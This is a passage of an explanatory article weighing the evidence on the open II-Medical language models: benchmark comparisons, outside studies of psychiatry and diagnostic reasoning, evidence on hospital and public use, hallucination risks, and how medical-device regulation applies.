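On the company's first set of ten tests, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 71.13 and II-Medical-8B averaged 70.49. For the second set, the company replaced GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with HealthBench, and II-Medical-8B scored higher, averaging 67.77 to HuatuoGPT-o1-72B's 66.97.

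HealthBench alone accounts for the reversal. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B scored 22.73 on it, over 17 points behind II-Medical-8B, which shifts the gap between their ten-test averages by 1.7 points. On the nine exams that both sets share, the larger model is still ahead by about one point. Including HealthBench makes sense, since a medical model should be able to talk to people. But Qwen3-8B beat HuatuoGPT-o1-72B by even more on that test, so Intelligent Internet's training doesn't explain the win.

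The claim is much better supported for II-Medical-8B-1706. That model beats HuatuoGPT-o1-72B on six of the nine exams, is at most 2.3 points behind on the other three, and averages 73.1 against 71.9. This is impressive for a model a ninth of the size, although the larger model came from an earlier generation and the field was moving quickly.

### How the scores compare in late 2026

By late 2026, other small models had far higher HealthBench scores. Chen and colleagues released HuatuoGPT-3 in October. In their paper, its 9-billion-parameter version scored 67.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8.

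HealthBench scores from other groups can't be compared directly with II-Medical's, because developers run the benchmark differently. Chen and colleagues give Qwen3-8B 45.9, while Intelligent Internet gives it 42.27. Versions of MedGemma-27B have scored 44.7, 46.5, 54.8, 59.0 and 65.0 in tests by Intelligent Internet, Vitabile and colleagues, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues. A model's lead over a common reference model in the same set-up is more informative than its raw score.

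Qwen3-8B can serve as that reference. II-Medical-8B-1706 beat it by 4.5 points after training on 2.2 million examples. Chen and colleagues trained the raw version of Qwen3-8B on only 20,000 examples, and their model beat the finished Qwen3-8B by 21 points. Half of those examples were open-ended questions with grading criteria like HealthBench's. The comparison is a little unfair to II-Medical, since Chen and colleagues trained their grader on GPT-4.1's judgements and then used GPT-4.1 to mark the test. But differences in set-up can't easily explain such a large gap.

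Length doesn't fully explain HuatuoGPT-3's scores either. On HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks for clinicians, the 9B model scored 68.3 against GPT-6 Astra's 62.5, with a different judge and a length correction. It is still far behind on specialist knowledge, scoring 38.7 on MedXpertQA against GPT-6 Astra's 64.4. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for the strongest models because it believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between their scores are mostly noise.

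MedPsy, which Vitabile and colleagues at the company Tether published in November, is closer to what Mostaque had in mind. Its 4B model is half the size of II-Medical-8B and beat MedGemma-27B on HealthBench by 7 to 9 points, depending on the judge. II-Medical-8B-1706 beat MedGemma by 0.3 points in Intelligent Internet's own test. The two models lead MedGemma by similar margins on MedQA and MedXpertQA, so MedPsy seems to match II-Medical on exams and do better in conversation.

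MedPsy-4B is also more practical on a phone. Its answers average 909 tokens, including the reasoning, and the compressed version ran on a OnePlus 13 using just under 4 gigabytes of memory. On a cheap board that generates two tokens a second, an average answer would still take over seven minutes.

Larger models have improved at conversation too. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a model about the size of II-Medical-32B-Preview. Training raised its score on HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 most difficult conversations, from 23.8 to 51.5 without lowering its exam scores. NAVER's team trained separate models for exam questions, diagnosis and conversation, then combined them into one, because training for one skill often damages another. In earlier work cited in the report, training Qwen3-32B on graded conversations raised its HealthBench Hard score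 from 9.5 to 33.2 but cut its MedXpertQA score from 22.4 to 17.6.

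## What outside tests show about accuracy and safety

Two published studies by researchers outside Intelligent Internet report scores for II-Medical-8B. In psychiatry, the model did well for its size but trailed larger models. When it had to choose which tests to order for a patient, it reached the right diagnosis only about half the time, the worst result in the comparison. Both studies used written cases and the original 8B model, which never went through the safety stage. As of December 2026, no clinical trial of any II-Medical model is known, and no hospital is known to use one.

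### Psychiatry

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 5,188 questions from psychiatry textbooks and casebooks into eleven tasks, and tests II-Medical-8B on two of them. The model wrote patient management plans for 337 case histories and answered 326 questions about psychiatric terms and concepts, such as the meaning of "thought withdrawal".

| Model | Parameters | Management plans | Terms and concepts |
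|---|---|---|---|
| JSL-MedLlama (medical) | 8 billion | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| II-Medical-8B (medical) | 8 billion | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 70 billion | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 27 billion | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 87.9 | 90.7 |

II-Medical-8B scores far higher than the other 8-billion-parameter model and slightly higher than a 70-billion-parameter one on management plans. It scores 6 to 8 points lower on plans and 9 to 11 points lower on terms than QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which generated most of the worked answers it was trained on. This makes sense if a small model can imitate a way of reasoning more easily than it can store all the facts. Fouda and colleagues didn't test Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell from their results whether the medical training helped.

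A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each answer with the textbook's and rated how similar their clinical content was from 0 to 100, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. A plan that matched the textbook on medication and therapy but left out asking about suicidal thoughts might still get a high score. The researchers chose the judge after comparing three candidates, but they acknowledge that it also graded its own answers and that psychiatrists still need to validate the benchmark.

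As the MedPsy tests also showed, the choice of judge can change scores a great deal. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave a set of answers to 500 HealthBench conversations a score of 24.7, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answers 42.0. The order of the models in the psychiatry table is therefore more trustworthy than their scores. Even the order could be slightly off, because the textbooks were probably in many models' training data and larger models tend to memorise more.

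Fouda and colleagues used the two tasks to screen medical models. MedGemma did best, so it was the only medical model they tested on the other nine tasks. II-Medical therefore has no scores for diagnosing psychiatric disorders or choosing treatments. None of the eleven tasks covers the dangers of talking to patients directly. If someone with paranoid delusions asks whether the neighbours are poisoning them, a model that agrees could do serious harm, and nobody has published a test of how II-Medical responds to such questions.

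### Choosing tests and reaching a diagnosis

Unlike an exam candidate, a doctor has to decide which tests to order and what to do if the results are unhelpful. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning published case reports into simulated patients. The model starts with the patient's complaint, history and physical examination. It lists possible diagnoses and orders tests, and a second model looks up the results in the case report or replies that a test is unavailable. After up to eight rounds, GPT-4o checks the final diagnosis.

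The researchers used the existing MedR-Bench cases and 300 harder cases of rare diseases. They tested II-Medical-8B as released, then again after training it further on this kind of task.

| Model | Correct on MedR-Bench | Correct on rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B, as released | 51% | 46% |
| MedGemma-27B | 65% | 63% |
| Baichuan-M3 (235 billion parameters) | 69% | 66% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 71% | 67% |
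| II-Medical-8B, retrained | 74% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 82% |

The released model missed many useful tests. On MedR-Bench, it ordered only 36% of the tests in the case reports, the lowest share of any model, although 59% of the tests it did order appeared in the reports, the highest share of any model.

A clinician who didn't know which model was which also reviewed 100 of the rare-disease cases. The clinician judged 44% of the released model's diagnoses correct, compared with 59% for o3-mini. About 40% of the tests it ordered were appropriate and 49% were redundant. Around one in ten was not rated safe, though o3-mini did slightly worse. Only one clinician reviewed the cases, but GPT-4o's judgments matched the clinician's on 91% of the diagnoses.

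Hsu and colleagues blame medical training data that teaches models to reason from complete information. That description fits II-Medical-8B's exam-heavy training. To fix the problem, they had GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3 work through 2,896 simulated cases. They then removed the parts where the leading diagnosis moved further from the correct one, or where the model changed its diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the tests it had just ordered. They measured this by counting the links between diseases and tests in medical knowledge graphs, which are databases of how medical concepts are related. The filtering left 32,681 training examples.

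They also trained the model on ideal investigations reconstructed from the case reports, in which every test was available and informative. It learned the format but got stuck when a test was unavailable, and it diagnosed no better than the released version did when told to follow the same steps. So the released model's low score was probably not due only to unfamiliar formatting.

The successful retraining made the model much better at diagnosis and cut redundant tests from 49% to 18%, but the share of tests rated safe stayed at about 89%.

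This work is a good example of why open weights are useful. The researchers downloaded a model, found a serious weakness and largely fixed it using four graphics cards. The retrained model also outperformed Baichuan-M3, one of its two teacher models, which is about 30 times its size. If the original model had been available only on a company's servers, the researchers would have needed the company's cooperation.

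It is much weaker evidence for the quality of II-Medical, because the improvement came from new examples that other models had written. Hsu and colleagues didn't report the obvious control, which would be to give the same training to Qwen3-8B, which is also open. It's therefore unclear whether the earlier medical training gave II-Medical a head start. In a later experiment that added RL, II-Medical-8B reached 66% on MedR-Bench, while the newer general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B went from 44% to 69%, so any head start over that model had disappeared by the end.

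The test is also harder than everyday medicine, because doctors tend to publish case reports about unusual patients and the simulator returns "unavailable" for sensible tests that the report doesn't mention. Mostaque could reasonably reply that a small model should pass these difficult cases to a larger one, but the small model would first have to identify them. A rare disease can begin with tiredness or a headache, and no published test measures whether II-Medical can identify cases it can't handle.

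Little outside research covers the 1706 version, which did have the safety stage. Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Long-form Generation on MedQA (test)* lists results from May 2026 for the plain model and for seven other ways of choosing its next token. On one measure, the plain model scored 79.2 and the alternatives ranged from 12.3 to 85.0. The leaderboard doesn't define the measure, so the scores are weak evidence of medical accuracy. They suggest that a model's answers can depend heavily on the settings in the app that runs it.

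### From exams to hospital patients

Two further studies bear on how far exam scores predict performance in a hospital. Neither tested II-Medical, but one tested the model underneath it.

Ren and colleagues built the MR-Bench benchmark from 1,000 hospital admissions of intensive-care patients. The model receives a patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and existing medication, along with eight options. It must pick the drugs missing from the prescription list or the procedures the patient needed. Some of the wrong options are drugs that interact badly with the right one.

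Qwen3-8B got 78% on MedQA but only 27% on the medication task and 60% on procedures. Its average of 43.6% was still the best of any model under 10 billion parameters, and GPT-5 managed only 64.1%. Part of the gap comes from the format, since these questions can have several right answers. The benchmark also treats what the hospital did as correct, although another doctor might reasonably have chosen a different drug. (MedQA has its own faults. Ren and colleagues found questions that refer to images the model never sees.)

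It is unclear whether II-Medical's extra training would help on MR-Bench, because the results for other medical models are mixed. MedGemma-4B scored 17% higher than its base model on exams, in relative terms, but 27% lower on MR-Bench. Medical models built on Llama, an older and weaker family from Meta, improved by 23% to 52%. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and m1-7B, built on the stronger Qwen2.5, barely changed. II-Medical-8B also has a strong base, so a small change seems more likely than a big one, but this is a guess because no one has run the test.

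*Medmarks* (2026) tested six recent medical models, not including II-Medical, and reports gains over their base models on most datasets.

In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on real records in French at Lausanne University Hospital. The hospital can't send patient data to outside services and has modest hardware, so it is the kind of setting where a local model should be most useful.

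The models were good at simple retrieval. When the researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur in long discharge letters, the best model found the answer almost every time. The models did poorly on harder tasks. Three clinicians rated their diagnoses and treatment plans for ten neurology patients, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. The best models scored about 0.34 out of 1 at finding names, addresses and other identifying details, while a much smaller program trained only for that task scored 0.94.

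Meditron3-Phi4, a medical version of Microsoft's Phi4, invented information in 11 of 20 translated letters, compared with 2 of 20 for Phi4. Xu and colleagues traced its poor translations to fine-tuning that had limited the length of its output. This fault might never show up on a multiple-choice exam, where each answer is only one character long.

II-Medical might have done better than these models, since it has a newer base and reasons step by step. Ten neurology cases are too few to rank models precisely, but the researchers only wanted to know whether any was good enough to use. Frequent serious errors, even in a small sample, are enough to decide that. They advise other hospitals to test a model on their own records and tasks before using it.

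### Use by the public

Members of the public may have no doctor to check a model's answers. The most relevant evidence on how they fare is a randomised study at Oxford by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). The researchers gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

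The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases. Both results were no better than the control group's. Users often left out important details, and the chatbots' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

II-Medical wasn't in this study, but the problem would probably affect it too. If someone types only "bad headache, what should I take?", the model has to ask whether the headache came on suddenly and whether the person's neck is stiff. The MedAction results suggest that gathering information is one of II-Medical's weaknesses.

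In Mostaque's defense, the control group could search the web, and a family in a village without internet can't. For that family, a tool no better than a search engine could still be much better than nothing, but it could also leave them worse off if it led them to put off a trip to the clinic. Only a trial with people without internet access could settle the question.

### The case for and against a downloadable doctor

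Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, lists wrong doses, made-up diseases and non-existent research papers as examples. It also warns that models are poor at judging how reliable their own answers are. A doctor may notice a dose that is ten times too high, but a patient probably won't, especially if the answer is worded confidently.

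Open models may hallucinate somewhat more than proprietary ones. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports average hallucination rates of 72.5% for open models and 62.6% for proprietary ones in a stress test of 15 models. Medical models did only slightly better than general ones, at 64% against 67%. The cases were complex, so rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

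Some errors will come from outdated knowledge. A copy of II-Medical installed today will keep recommending a drug that a regulator withdraws next year. Other errors will come from the model's reliance on American and Indian exam questions. A fever that is usually caused by flu in Ohio may well be caused by malaria in Malawi, and good advice also depends on which drugs the local clinic stocks.

Intelligent Internet may never hear about the mistakes that downloaded copies of II-Medical make. If the model gives a hundred families the same wrong dose of paracetamol for a baby, each family sees only its own conversation, but a company running a chatbot on its own servers could spot the pattern.

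But the same isolation protects patients' privacy. Xu and colleagues point out that privacy law in Europe and the United States gives hospitals a strong reason to keep records on their own machines. Many of them could not realistically use a language model unless it ran locally. *Med-HEAL* (2026) also cites local use as a main attraction of open models for healthcare institutions. The lack of automatic updates helps too, because a hospital that has tested one version knows exactly what it is running.

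Openness also makes independent testing easier. Fouda and colleagues dropped Google's Med-PaLM 2 from their later tests because medical use required Google's formal approval. Nobody needed permission to test II-Medical, and Hsu and colleagues could publish an unflattering result and a way to improve it.

This is a strong argument for releasing models to researchers but a weaker one for giving them to patients, because the freedom to test a model protects people only once someone tests it. In the 19 months after II-Medical-8B came out, outside testing consisted of two psychiatry tasks and a set of simulated diagnoses. A sensible next step would be to have the 1706 version answer a few hundred real questions from the people it is meant for, with local doctors checking the answers for dangerous advice.

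### When software becomes a medical device

Whether regulators require such evidence depends largely on what a product is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. That purpose is defined by the label, instructions, promotional material and statements. General-purpose software doesn't become a device just because a hospital uses it. US law also depends on intended use, which the FDA can judge partly from advertising and public statements.

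A start-up that builds an app on II-Medical and markets it for diagnosing rashes will normally have to meet the rules for medical devices, even though someone else trained the model and it is free to use. In the EU, that generally means producing clinical evidence and having an outside body assess the app before it goes on sale.

It is less clear whether medical device law applies to Intelligent Internet itself. Its notice that the model is for research only suggests that the law doesn't apply, but its "doctor-level" promise and Mostaque's suggestion that listeners use the model today suggest that it does. No regulator is known to have ruled on the question. Device law mostly applies to suppliers, so even a strict ruling would do little about the copies already on people's laptops.
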